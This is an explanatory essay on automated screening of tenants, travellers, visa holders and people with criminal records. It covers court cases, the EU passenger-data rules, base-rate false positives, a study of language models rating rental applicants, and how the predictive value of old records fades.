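US regulators have acted on several cases involving errors in tenant screening. In 2018 the screening company RealPage agreed to pay $3 million after the Federal Trade Commission alleged that its software required an exact match only on the last name. AppFolio agreed to pay $4.25 million in 2020 over inaccurate and outdated records. TransUnion's rental screening business agreed to pay $15 million in 2023 over eviction data that allegedly included sealed cases and multiple entries for the same case. All three companies settled,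 so no court tested the allegations, and the penalties don't show what share of reports are wrong. A consumer group's suit over alleged errors in reports from another company, RentGrow, survived a motion to dismiss in November 2025, according to EPIC's *Judge Says DC Consumer Protection Law May Hold Tenant Screening Company Liable* (2025).

### An eviction filing is only a claim

A record can also belong to the right person and still mislead. An eviction case begins when a landlord files a claim in court, and the tenant's name usually enters the public record then, before a judge has looked at the case. The tenant may pay what they owe, win, or reach an agreement and stay, or the landlord may drop the case. Only some filings end in a judgment against the tenant, but a report that lists a filing without its outcome makes all of these tenants look alike.

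For *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (2021), Porton, Gromis and Desmond examined 3.6 million court records from 12 states and found that, on average, 22% were ambiguous about how the case ended or gave a false picture of the tenant's history. An ambiguous record isn't necessarily false, so the share of tenants whom the records misrepresent could be well below 22%. But that figure covers only errors in the court records, and a screening company adds more when it attaches cases to the wrong people.

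An eviction filing can still be informative. If three landlords in a row have filed against someone for unpaid rent, the fourth has reason to worry, whatever the judges decided. But a program that merely counts evictions would treat Monica Douglas, who says she lost her home to her landlord's relative, like a tenant who had stopped paying.

### Carmen Arroyo and CrimSAFE

A criminal charge is only an accusation, but one kept Carmen Arroyo's son out of her home for more than a year. An accident in July 2015 left Mikhail Arroyo unable to walk, talk or care for himself. In April 2016 he was ready to leave a nursing home, and his mother asked to move with him into a two-bedroom apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut. The building's manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE on April 26.

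The report on Carmen Arroyo's son listed his credit as accepted with conditions. Under his criminal history, it had the words "Record(s) Found" and an instruction to verify that the records applied to him and to follow the building's own policies. The on-site manager couldn't verify the records because WinnResidential had switched off her access to the details. CrimSAFE shows them by default, but WinnResidential's executives feared that leasing staff would let their own interests, such as commissions, affect their decisions. The manager told Arroyo that her son's application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

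CoreLogic wouldn't release the file without authority from Mikhail, and for several months it asked for a power of attorney, which he could no longer grant. It later agreed to accept his mother's certificate of conservatorship, the court document that put her in charge of his affairs, but her copies didn't show the required seal. In December, after a housing group stepped in, she learned from WinnResidential that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from before the accident. A court there withdrew the charge in April 2017. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, ten days after a state hearing on her complaint and nearly 14 months after rejecting him. WinnResidential and the building's owner later agreed to pay $50,000.

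Someone with the authority to open the record could have seen in minutes that it concerned a minor theft charge, with no conviction, against a man who now couldn't leave his bed without help. On April 4, three weeks before the rejection, federal housing officials had warned landlords that an arrest without a conviction couldn't justify turning someone away, and CoreLogic had passed the warning on to its customers. WinnResidential's executives could see the record, yet the company said in its answer to the state complaint that it didn't know the facts behind such findings and trusted its vendor's results.

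Arroyo also sued CoreLogic, arguing that CrimSAFE had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants. In 2023 the district court rejected that claim because WinnResidential had made the decision, but found that CoreLogic had violated credit-reporting law by making it impossible for her to get the file for several months. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for CoreLogic on both claims. Unlike the lower court, it held that the Fair Housing Act, the main federal law against housing discrimination, can apply to screening companies. But it held that a company is liable only if it directly causes the refusal, and here the landlord had chosen which records counted, who could see them and what to do about them. On the credit-reporting claim, the judges reasoned that Arroyo had never sent a valid certificate, so CoreLogic's demands hadn't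 prevented her from getting the file.

Arroyo argued that WinnResidential had simply relayed CoreLogic's decision. CoreLogic's marketing gives this some support, since in 2015 the company promised to deliver an "accept/decline leasing decision" and to spare staff from interpreting records. The judges answered that the policy behind the decision was WinnResidential's own. They seem right about who wrote the rule, but it doesn't follow that anyone at WinnResidential had considered Mikhail Arroyo's case before rejecting him.

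### Louis v. SafeRent

In Mary Louis's case, the rule came from the screening company. Her lawyers said its formula counted her debts but not her voucher or her long record of paying rent. According to a report reposted by the AI Incident Database, her son, who was also named on the voucher, had a high credit score and could have helped if she fell behind.

A voucher protects the landlord more than a fixed subsidy would, because the public share of the rent rises if the tenant's income falls. In 2021, voucher-holders in Massachusetts paid an average of $423 a month towards rent and utilities, and housing authorities paid landlords $1,159. If a voucher-holder misses a payment, the landlord loses about 27% of the total. A voucher-holder would therefore have to miss payments nearly four times as often as an unsubsidised tenant to cost the landlord as much in lost rent. The real advantage is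 smaller, because evictions and repairs cost the same whoever pays the rent, but a score that ignores the voucher gives this advantage no weight.

The plaintiffs' disparate impact claim was that the formula disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by relying on credit history and non-housing debts while ignoring the voucher, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*. The complaint cites median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers in October 2021. It also proposes a less harmful alternative, considering non-housing debts only when an applicant has no landlord references. That rule would have excluded Louis's non-housing debts, because Louis had two such references.

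SafeRent replied that landlords made the final decisions, the same defence that succeeded in Connecticut. In July 2023, six days after the Connecticut ruling, the Massachusetts court let most of the case go ahead and held that the Fair Housing Act covered the company, according to NCLC's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*. The cases differ because WinnResidential could change every CrimSAFE setting, whereas Louis's landlord couldn't see or change SafeRent's formula. The Massachusetts case settled before any court could decide how much that difference matters.

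SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), of which as much as $1.1 million could go to the plaintiffs' lawyers. A judge approved the deal on November 20, 2024. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, the company maintained that its scores were legal and that litigation was slow and expensive.

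The agreement also changes SafeRent's reports for five years. SafeRent sells several versions of its score. Landlords who use the "affordable" version now get the underlying records without a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation. Landlords who use the other versions must certify that the applicant has no housing voucher, or they get only the records. During that period, SafeRent can resume scoring voucher holders only if an outside body, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, finds the new score valid for them.

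In effect, the settlement requires a person at the landlord's office to look at a voucher-holder's records and decide. But it doesn't require that person to weigh the voucher or read a reference. SafeRent may still pass on a credit score from another company, such as a FICO score, and a landlord who wants a quick answer could set a minimum for that score instead. Louis's weak credit would then count against her again.

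### Does a score predict missed rent?

Landlords have good reasons to screen. A tenant who stops paying can usually stay until a court orders them out, while the landlord still has to pay the mortgage and taxes. Someone who owns four apartments loses a quarter of their rental income when one tenant stops paying. Applicants know far more about their finances than the landlord does, and a current landlord who wants a tenant to leave has a motive to give them a good reference. CoreLogic also advertises safer buildings, less work for staff and more consistent decisions. Consistency protects applicants too, because landlords have long relied on rough proxies that often correlate with race, according to *A Home for Digital Equity*, an article in the California Law Review.

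All this supports screening in general, but it supports a particular score only if low scorers pay less reliably. SafeRent told landlords in its marketing that they could generally expect someone with a score of 395 to do better than someone with 385, a very fine distinction on a 600-point scale. The company says it chooses and weights its factors by how well they predict tenants' behaviour, but it doesn't publish the weights. A lawyer for the plaintiffs said in Greater Boston Legal Services' *Rental Applicants Using Housing Vouchers Settle Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action Against SafeRent* (2024) that there is no evidence that credit scores predict whether tenants can pay their rent.

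That may go too far, since people who are behind on several debts presumably have less money left for rent. But lenders designed credit scores to predict late loan payments, and people treat rent differently. The complaint cites a 2019 Federal Reserve survey of people who expected to leave at least one bill unpaid. Among them, 45% would miss a credit card payment, but only 23% would miss their rent or mortgage. A poor credit record could therefore help predict missed rent and still make the risk look much greater than it is.

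A good test would compare tenants' scores with their later payments, though it would miss most people with low scores, because landlords reject them. It should also examine voucher-holders separately, because a score that predicts whether other tenants will pay might not do so for people whose rent is mostly guaranteed.

Landlords appear to rely heavily on scores anyway. One property told Douglas that its leasing manager received an approve-or-deny comment without the detailed credit information behind it. This matches what Louis's landlord and WinnResidential said. But all three statements come from disputes with rejected applicants, who are the most likely to have met an inflexible landlord, so the statements don't show how often landlords make exceptions.

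German landlords also use credit scores, though the applicant often supplies the document. SCHUFA, the main German credit agency, scores residents from 0 to 100, and landlords use the score to choose among large pools of applicants, according to Kern, Stevens and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Peeking Inside the Schufa Blackbox*, doesn't measure how common this is or whether the score predicts missed rent. The EU's top court has ruled that producing such a score can itself count as an automated decision. SCHUFA keeps its formula secret. Still, applicants who order their own record can spot a mistake before a landlord sees it, whereas Carmen Arroyo spent months trying to see her son's record.

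### Language models as screeners

A landlord could also ask a general-purpose language model to judge the application instead of using the screening company's formula. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), Maxim Chupilkin asked 18 such models to rate applications for a $1,500-a-month apartment from 0 to 100. Every applicant earned $60,000 and had a credit score of 680, good references and no missed rent in five years. The 32 profiles differed only in age, race, sex, citizenship and education, and each model rated each profile ten times.

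The average rating was about 88.5. Black applicants scored 1.6 points higher than white applicants, people with degrees 1.2 points higher than people without, and women 0.7 points higher than men. Age and citizenship made almost no difference on average. White men without degrees were rated lowest, 3.6 points below Black women with degrees. All 18 models favoured Black applicants, so the pattern wasn't limited to one company's product.

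With a minimum of 70, gaps this small would rarely change the decision, because nearly everyone would pass. They would matter if the landlord set the minimum near 88 or always picked the highest-rated applicant. The prompts also stated each applicant's race and sex, which a real application might not do. Models may respond differently when they have to infer these from a name.

The result is compatible with the complaint against SafeRent, because Chupilkin gave everyone the same credit score, whereas the complaint relies on a 113-point gap between the median scores of white and Black consumers. A model could favour a Black applicant over a white applicant with an identical file and still reject Black applicants more often overall, because their credit scores are lower on average.

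## How security screening flags people

Unlike a rejected tenant, a traveller flagged by a security agency may not know it. The traveller may notice only a longer wait at the border, or nothing, and the agency will often refuse to confirm that the flag exists. Security threats are also much rarer than missed rent, so most of the agencies' flags are wrong even when the software is good.

Security screening can flag people through watchlist matching, which compares a person's identity with a list of people already under suspicion. It can also use risk rules, which test the details of a journey for patterns that officials associate with crime, and so can flag people nobody has suspected before. Continuous checks go on after a person has received a visa or a security clearance, and can lead an agency to revoke it.

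### Watchlists

In the United States, agencies such as the FBI nominate people for a central terrorist watchlist, and staff at an FBI-run screening centre accept or reject the nominations. The usual standard is reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts but far less evidence than a criminal conviction. Smaller lists draw on the central one. A match with the no-fly list keeps a person off the plane, while a match with the "selectee" list leads to a more thorough search. For years the government told nobody whether they were listed. US citizens and permanent residents can now ask whether they are on the no-fly list, but most foreigners still get no answer.

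Rahinah Ibrahim was put on the no-fly list because an FBI agent misread a form. Ibrahim, a Malaysian citizen, was studying for a doctorate at Stanford in November 2004 when the agent nominated her for several watchlists. The form asked him to tick the lists she should not be on, but he ticked the ones she should be on. On January 2, 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Ibrahim, who had arrived in a wheelchair after surgery, and held her for about two hours.

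She flew out the next day, but the State Department revoked her visa that month and she could not return, even for the trial in her lawsuit, *Ibrahim v. DHS*. The agent discovered his mistake only in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ordered the government to correct every record that the mistake had affected. He compared bad information in the government's linked databases to "a bad credit report that will never go away". The government conceded that Ibrahim was no threat, but in 2009 officials had put her back on the central watchlist under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard.

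A person, not an algorithm, made the mistake about Ibrahim, and the airline's computer passed it on unchanged. An employee who double-checked the match at the airport would have confirmed it, because Ibrahim was the woman on the list. To help her, a reviewer would have had to see the agent's form and ask him why he had filled it in that way.

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in California, which ordered his credit report from TransUnion. The report carried an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American businesses may not deal. The dealership refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car, and he cancelled a family holiday in Mexico. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, the loosest kind of matching that tenant screeners have used. The Treasury list often gives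 birth dates as well, and a glance at Ramirez's would have been enough to rule him out.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to a business could sue over the inaccuracy. The majority held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, because their misleading alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in dissent that the company could not confirm that any alert it had sold was accurate.

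Incentives probably explain what happened to Ramirez. A dealer risks a heavy penalty for selling to someone on the Treasury's list, but loses only one sale by turning away the wrong Ramirez. Secrecy can't be the explanation, because the Treasury publishes the list.

### Risk rules for air passengers

The European Union has the best-documented system of risk rules. It uses the passenger name record (PNR), the file an airline creates for a booking, which can include the route, travel agency, means of payment, seat and baggage. Passengers or travel agents supply these details, and nobody verifies them.

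Airlines send the records to a national Passenger Information Unit 24 to 48 hours before departure. Software there compares them with police databases of wanted people and objects, such as stolen passports, and then with the risk rules. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives examples of these rules. One flags passengers who booked through an agency that traffickers are known to use. Others flag a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay.

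A rule of this kind can flag people who are on no list. In one case, officials wrote a rule after arresting several drug smugglers, and it led them to a passenger unknown to the police who was carrying 4 kg of heroin. But national authorities chose which cases to send to the Commission, so the cases probably leave out innocent travellers whom the rules flagged.

A member of the unit's staff confirms or discards each match. The unit passes confirmed matches to the police, customs or another authority, which may question the passenger, search their bags or make an arrest. Airlines and governments must tell passengers that the authorities process their data, but a passenger will normally never hear of a match that the unit discards.

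### Why most flags are false

In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000,000 travellers are dangerous. A screening program flags 9 of the 10, but it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the harmless travellers, or about 1,000 people. Although the program is right about 99.9% of harmless travellers, only 9 of the roughly 1,009 people it flags, or about 0.9%, are dangerous.

The cause is the base rate. If one traveller in ten were dangerous, matching the share of bad payers in the earlier apartment example, the same program would flag 90,000 dangerous people and 900 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags would be right. A vendor could truthfully advertise the same error rates in both settings.

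Human review can help, but the reviewer has to be very good at telling dangerous people from harmless ones. The odds that a flagged person is dangerous start at 9 to 1,000. Review multiplies those odds by the share of dangerous people the reviewer keeps flagged divided by the share of harmless people kept flagged. To make the odds even, that ratio must be about 111.

| What the reviewer does | Dangerous people still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Share of flagged people who are dangerous |
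|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Guesses, clearing half of each group | 4 or 5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Clears 90% of the harmless and none of the dangerous | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Clears 99% of the harmless and one of the dangerous | 8 | 10 | 44% |

A reviewer who guesses clears 500 harmless people, but also half of the dangerous people the program flagged. To do better, the reviewer needs information the program didn't use, such as a photograph, a passport number or details from the agency that made the watchlist entry. Looking at the same two matching names again is no better than guessing. Reviewing flags also can't catch the tenth dangerous traveller, because the program never flagged that person.

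How much 1,000 false flags matter depends on what the agency does about them. If an official spends two minutes reading each booking, the false flags take about 33 hours to review, which is little work for finding 9 dangerous people. If the agency bans everyone it flags from flying, it grounds 111 harmless people for each dangerous one.

### How many matches European reviewers discard

Reviewers in the EU discarded most of the software's flags in 2019. According to the Commission, software flagged 0.59% of all passengers whose data the national units had collected, and the units passed on 0.11% after review. Germany has published newer figures in answers to questions from members of parliament. The Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) covers 2024, and its *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026)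 covers 2025.

| | Flagged by software, as a share of passengers | Passed on after review | Share of flags that reviewers did not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 81% |
| Germany, 2024 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 58% |
| Germany, 2025 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 59% |

These shares are far better than the 99% in the invented example, mainly because the task is easier. Police databases include stolen passports and people whom an officer merely wants to locate, both much more common than terrorists. A confirmed match also means only that a staff member thought the passenger was probably the right person, or that the booking deserved a closer look, not that the passenger was dangerous.

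Germany's 2025 figures cover 176.9 million passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once. About 247,000 led to a match, and about 100,000 of those matches remained after review. In 12,819 cases involving alerts on people, officers then found the passenger, confirmed they were the wanted person and took action. They made 1,556 arrests, refused entry to 458 people and carried out 5,408 targeted checks. In most of the remaining cases, they found out where someone was living or watched them discreetly. The German government has no figures on the outcomes of another 76,204 referrals, which concerned objects.

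It isn't clear why German reviewers confirm about two matches in five when the EU-wide figure for 2019 was less than one in five. Germany may write tighter rules or count differently, and matching on a passport number is much more reliable than matching on a name. The German figures also don't give a separate confirmation rate for risk rules. Only 4,615 of the 2025 cases came from these rules, and Germany had 83 of them in use that October, according to the Bundesregierung. A separate rate would be especially useful because a passenger who matches a rule may have given no earlier reason for suspicion.

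The German unit has about 100 staff. Even if all of them only reviewed matches, each would handle about 11 cases per working day, which would still leave much more time per case than the minute recruiters gave each applicant.

### Ligue des droits humains

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the passenger-data law, and the case went to the EU's top court. In case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) noted that reviewers had rejected at least five in six automated matches in 2018 and 2019. (On the Commission's rounded figures, the share for 2019 was slightly lower.) The judges upheld the law, but they reasoned that a system with so many false positives is suitable for fighting crime only if the human check works properly, so they set out what that check must involve.

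A person must review each match individually. The unit may pass a match on only if the reviewer finds something that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. It must give its staff clear and objective criteria for reviewing matches and keep records of what they do. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The risk rules must also take account of facts that point towards innocence. Even a neutrally worded rule must not put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or health.

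The Court also ruled out self-learning systems, which can change the risk criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It held that such systems can't meet the legal requirement that the criteria be "pre-determined". The judges added that if nobody can tell why a program matched a passenger, the reviewer can't check the reasons and the passenger can't challenge them in court. Metropolitan's staff likewise couldn't check the reasons for Mary Louis's score, though no comparable rule protected her. The wording still seems to allow a model to find patterns in old data and propose rules that officials then examine and finalize, and much of this work may be done that way in future.

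Governments have been slow to comply. Nearly three years after the ruling, the EU's data protection authorities complained of a substantial lack of implementation across the member states in the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). It is also unclear what authorities must tell passengers. The judges said people must be able to understand how the rules work well enough to decide whether to go to court, though not necessarily see the rules themselves. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, this implies that the authorities must notify people after a verified match, which most national laws did not expressly require.

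### Continuous checks on visas and clearances

A watchlist or risk rule usually affects people when they travel, but the US State Department checks visa holders all the time. TRT World's *US says all 55 million visas subject to review* quotes an official as saying that these checks cover more than 55 million people and that the department revokes a visa whenever there are "indications of a potential ineligibility". These include signs that someone has overstayed, committed a crime or supported a terrorist organisation. The department uses police, immigration and intelligence records and, increasingly, social media accounts that applicants must disclose.

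"Indications of a potential ineligibility" is a low standard as the official worded it, since an indication can be wrong and a potential ineligibility may not exist. Yet a revoked visa stops the holder from returning to the United States and can lead to deportation. The department's rules call for notifying the holder where practicable, but the notice may give little more than a legal ground and can arrive after the decision. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that courts have no power to review these decisions, though judges have resisted that argument in several prominent cases.

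The department revoked more than 175,000 visas between January 2025 and August 2026, according to *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* (Greene, 2026). That is roughly one for every 300 current visas. The department said most of the revocations were due to criminal activity. Gulf News' *Trump's immigration crackdown* adds that most followed "law enforcement encounters", with assault, drunk driving, theft and drugs among the main causes. Some of these people had committed grave crimes. But an encounter with the police isn't a conviction. Mikhail Arroyo had one, and the court withdrew the charge. The total doesn't show how many revocations were mistaken.

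Government lawyers and officials said in court in April 2025 that immigration officials had run the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database and got about 6,400 matches. The Associated Press reported that one official received a spreadsheet of 734 students and replied within 24 hours with instructions to terminate all their records in SEVIS, the database that tracks students' legal status. Akshar Patel, a student in Texas, was on the spreadsheet because of a 2018 reckless driving charge that had since been dropped. Judge Ana Reyes said the speed suggested that nobody had looked at the records individually. The government restored many students' status that month, after numerous lawsuits.

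So a person was involved between the match and the decision, but this did not change the outcome. Patel's match seems to have been correct in the narrow sense that he was the person in the database. But anyone who read the whole entry could have seen that it was a poor reason to end his studies.

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting an AI-assisted programme called "Catch and Revoke" to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. The department has since widened its social media checks. In August 2026 it was preparing to extend them to foreign journalists, according to a memo described in Business Today's *US to screen social media of foreign journalists applying for visas*. The department would not confirm the memo. There are no public data on how often the software wrongly flags a post or how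 often staff discard its flags.

Errors of this kind would also be harder to settle than a mistaken identity. A birth date can prove that Sergio Ramirez is not the man on the Treasury's list, but two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a post about Gaza supports terrorism. A reviewer who knows what the department is looking for may well read the post the department's way. Rights advocates object that the checks discourage lawful speech, which could happen even if every flag were accurate, because visa holders don't know which posts would be flagged.

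Software also continuously checks criminal, financial and terrorism records for new entries about people who hold US security clearances, which give them access to secret information. Clearance holders must report certain events themselves. Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, but an analyst first checks that an alert concerns the right person and is serious enough to investigate. Someone who then stands to lose a clearance normally gets written reasons and a chance to answer them, under guidelines that also weigh rehabilitation. By contrast, a visa holder arrested for drunk driving may just get an email saying that the visa has been revoked.

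### ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System, or ETIAS, will screen visitors who don't need a visa, such as Americans and Britons. Applicants enter most of the data themselves. The form asks for identity and passport details, education, occupation, criminal convictions and past travel to war zones, according to austria.info's *ETIAS*. Software will compare the answers with EU and international databases, a set of risk rules, and a watchlist to which member states and Europol, the EU's police agency, contribute.

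If nothing matches, the applicant should get permission within minutes. If something does, the law sends the application to people:

1. Staff at a central unit run by Frontex, the EU's border agency, check whether the matching record really belongs to the applicant. If it doesn't, the application goes through.
2. If the match stands or remains in doubt, officials in the responsible country process the application manually. They can ask for documents or invite the applicant to an interview.
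3. The officials grant or refuse permission. A refusal must state the grounds, and the applicant can appeal.

A decision should come within four days, but it can take up to 14 days longer if the officials need more information, or up to 30 days longer if they want an interview.

The ETIAS rules may use age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. These describe what kind of person the applicant is, whereas the European rules for flight bookings mostly concern what a passenger has done. A reviewer can't correct an ETIAS match by checking the facts, because the applicant really is, say, a 25-year-old man from a particular city with no degree. The law therefore forbids automatic refusal based on such a match. Officials must assess the applicant's risk individually, and they need evidence about him personally to refuse him.

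Nobody knows yet whether they will do this well, because ETIAS has not started. In *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain*, Donmez (2026) reported in August that problems with another border system, which records entries, exits and biometric data, had contributed to the delay. By mid-October a 2026 launch looked unlikely, according to Rowland (2026) in *ETIAS*.

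### The case for secrecy and for tolerating false flags

Agencies keep watchlists and risk rules secret because the people they are looking for would adapt. A terrorist group that could ask which of its members were listed would know whom to send, and might work out who had informed on the others. The German government (Bundesregierung) declined to publish even the names of the airlines connected to its passenger-data system, saying the answer could help outsiders understand what the security agencies can do. This argument has some force, since a smuggler who had the list could book with an airline that wasn't on it.

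The argument for secrecy is strongest for the exact content of a rule. A courier who knows that last-minute cash bookings attract attention can pay by card a month ahead (although the Commission has published that example). The argument is much weaker as a reason to withhold the grounds for a decision from everyone who could check them. The Court of Justice ruled that the authorities may keep the exact criteria from the passenger during the administrative procedure. If the passenger goes to court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence, and the passenger must be able to do the same unless state security is at stake.

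Agencies tolerate false positives because they think it is far worse to miss an attacker, who could kill hundreds of people, than to flag a harmless passenger, who usually loses a few minutes. The Court accepted a version of this, reasoning that the European system had already identified passengers who posed a risk and that its errors did not make it useless. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), from a network of digital rights groups, argues that the error rate is too high for the system to be suitable, even with manual review. Verfassungsblog points out that the judges never said how many false positives would be too many.

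EDRi's objection seems too strong when a reviewer discards the false match before anyone approaches the passenger, though the passenger still loses some privacy. The agencies' argument is weak when people are penalised before any careful review, which may never happen. Ibrahim had to litigate for eight years before the government corrected a mistake that the agent recognised when her lawyers showed him the form.

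## How screening treats a person's past and whether it can register change

The watchlist entry on Rahinah Ibrahim was wrong from the day the agent made it, but most records that count against people are accurate at first and become misleading as the person changes. Whether a screening system can register that change depends partly on how its designers factor the past into the score. Even a well-designed system will often register it late or miss it.

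### How an old event enters a score

A screening system can give a past event the same weight forever, as with a person's age at first arrest. It can also reduce that weight over time, so that a conviction counts against an applicant less each year. Or it can keep the event's weight constant and give credit for later behaviour, such as paying rent on time. RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalan prisons use, combines static features, which stay the same, with dynamic ones, which can change, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026).

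A single model can use both facts about a person's past that change with time and facts that are permanent. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a model that identifies people at high risk of returning to jail so that staff can offer them help. Of the 100 people it ranked highest, more than 80 had left jail within the previous 60 days, compared with fewer than 10% of everyone else. That part of their score could improve within months. But about three-quarters of the high-risk group had also first entered jail before age 25, which they cannot change.

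Suppose a landlord requires 550 points, a clean record earns 600 and a conviction costs 120 (the numbers are invented). Without a time term, the formula is

Score = 600 − 120 × C

where C is 1 for someone with a conviction and 0 for anyone else. With a time term that halves the penalty every four years, it becomes

Score = 600 − 120 × C × (1/2)^(t/4)

where t is the number of years since the conviction. The table also includes a seven-year lookback period of the kind that CrimSAFE's customers set.

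| Years since the conviction | No time term | Seven-year lookback | Penalty halves every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 480 | 499 |
| 4 | 480 | 480 | 540 |
| 6 | 480 | 480 | 558 |
| 8 | 480 | 600 | 570 |
| 20 | 480 | 600 | 596 |

The fixed penalty keeps this applicant out for life, while the fading penalty lets them in shortly after five years. The lookback period makes them wait seven years, and then their score jumps by 120 points overnight, although their risk hardly changed that day.

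Credit for later behaviour could shorten the wait. If each year of documented on-time rent added 10 points, the applicant with a four-year-old conviction would need only one such year to pass under the fading formula. They could earn those points only if a landlord had accepted them in the meantime.

### How long a record predicts an arrest

How quickly a past offence should count for less is a factual question, and standard reoffending figures are a poor guide. They usually start from the day people leave prison or court, so they include everyone who returns within months. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *A radical new approach to measuring recidivism risk* explains that such figures overstate the risk from an applicant who has lived in the community for years without trouble.

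Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura measured how the risk of another arrest falls with time, using 25 years of records for 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980. For each year they calculated a hazard rate, which is the chance that someone who has not been rearrested so far will be arrested that year. *"Redemption" in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (National Institute of Justice, 2009) reports how long this rate took to fall to the arrest rate of all people of the same age. After a first arrest at 18, it took 3.8 years for burglary, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 7.7 years for robbery. It took longer for people who were younger when first arrested. For robbery, it took 8.5 years after an arrest at 16 and 4.4 years after one at 20.

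These waits are short partly because the benchmark is lenient. The general population includes people with long records, and young people in New York in the 1980s had a high arrest rate. When the 1980 group's risk fell to the benchmark, its members still had roughly a 10% chance of arrest within a year. Many employers would want a lower risk. *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2012) added people first arrested in 1985 and 1990 and data from Florida and Illinois, and also calculated the wait for a stricter threshold.

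| First arrest | Years until the yearly risk falls below 10% | Years until it falls below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 4–7 | 11–15 |
| Drugs | 4 | 10–14 |
| Property crime | 3–4 | 8–11 |

Moving the threshold from 10% to 3% at least doubles most of the waits, a bigger effect than changing the offence, the state or the year. The data can't show which threshold is right. The Consumer Data Industry Association, whose members sell background reports, argued that no single gap in risk makes two applicants similar for every purpose (CDIA, 2010). This is true, but it doesn't justify ignoring time, since the risk falls whatever threshold an employer picks. A strict threshold is also awkward to defend, because *Redeemed compared to whom?* finds that many employees without any record would fail the standards that employers might set for people who have one.

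*Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022), a later study from the research organisation RAND, turned this into a rule for anyone who builds a screening model. Under this "reset principle", the model should estimate a person's risk as of the day of the background check, not the day of the conviction or release. Bushway and colleagues tested such a model on the conviction records of more than a million people in North Carolina. After enough time without a new conviction, even the people who had started with the highest risk came to resemble those who had started with the lowest.

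According to RAND's *Having Trouble Finding Good Workers?* (2026), someone whose first conviction was for a misdemeanour at 22 has a 3% chance of another conviction in the first year, 2% in the fifth and 1.6% in the eighth. A 20-year-old with no convictions has about a 2% chance of getting a first one within a year. The reconviction risks are much lower than Blumstein and Nakamura's figures, but they describe a minor offender and count only convictions, which are rarer than arrests. RAND also says that the vast majority of people with records don't reoffend. In one group of five states, 80% didn't within a decade, but in two other states the figure was 66%.

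Employers often care most about the type of offence. According to RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024), the type adds little to predictions of reoffending once an employer knows how long ago the last conviction was, how many there were and how old the person is. Blumstein and Nakamura, however, found that people with a violent first offence were more likely than others to commit a violent second one, though the link weakened with time. A company hiring drivers for disabled passengers therefore has some reason to treat a recent assault differently from a recent theft, but much less reason to do so when both offences are old.

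### Criminal records and tenancies

A landlord needs to know about missed rent and trouble in the building, and HUD, the US housing department, points out that a rearrest rate may be a poor proxy for either. *Success in Housing* (Warren, 2019) examined tenancies directly, covering 10,509 households between 2010 and 2017 in buildings run by four nonprofit landlords, most of them in the Minneapolis area. About 28% of the households included an adult with a criminal conviction. Warren counted a tenancy as a failure if it ended for reasons such as a lease violation, unpaid rent or a departure without notice.

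An estimated 17% of comparable households without a conviction would have failed. The estimate was 27% for those with a felony conviction from the two years before moving in, 24% for a felony two to five years old, 19% for one five to seven years old and 15% for anything older. The last two estimates didn't differ significantly from 17%, and neither did those for misdemeanours more than two years old. Of 15 types of offence, only four were significantly linked to failure: major drug crimes, property crimes, assault and fraud.

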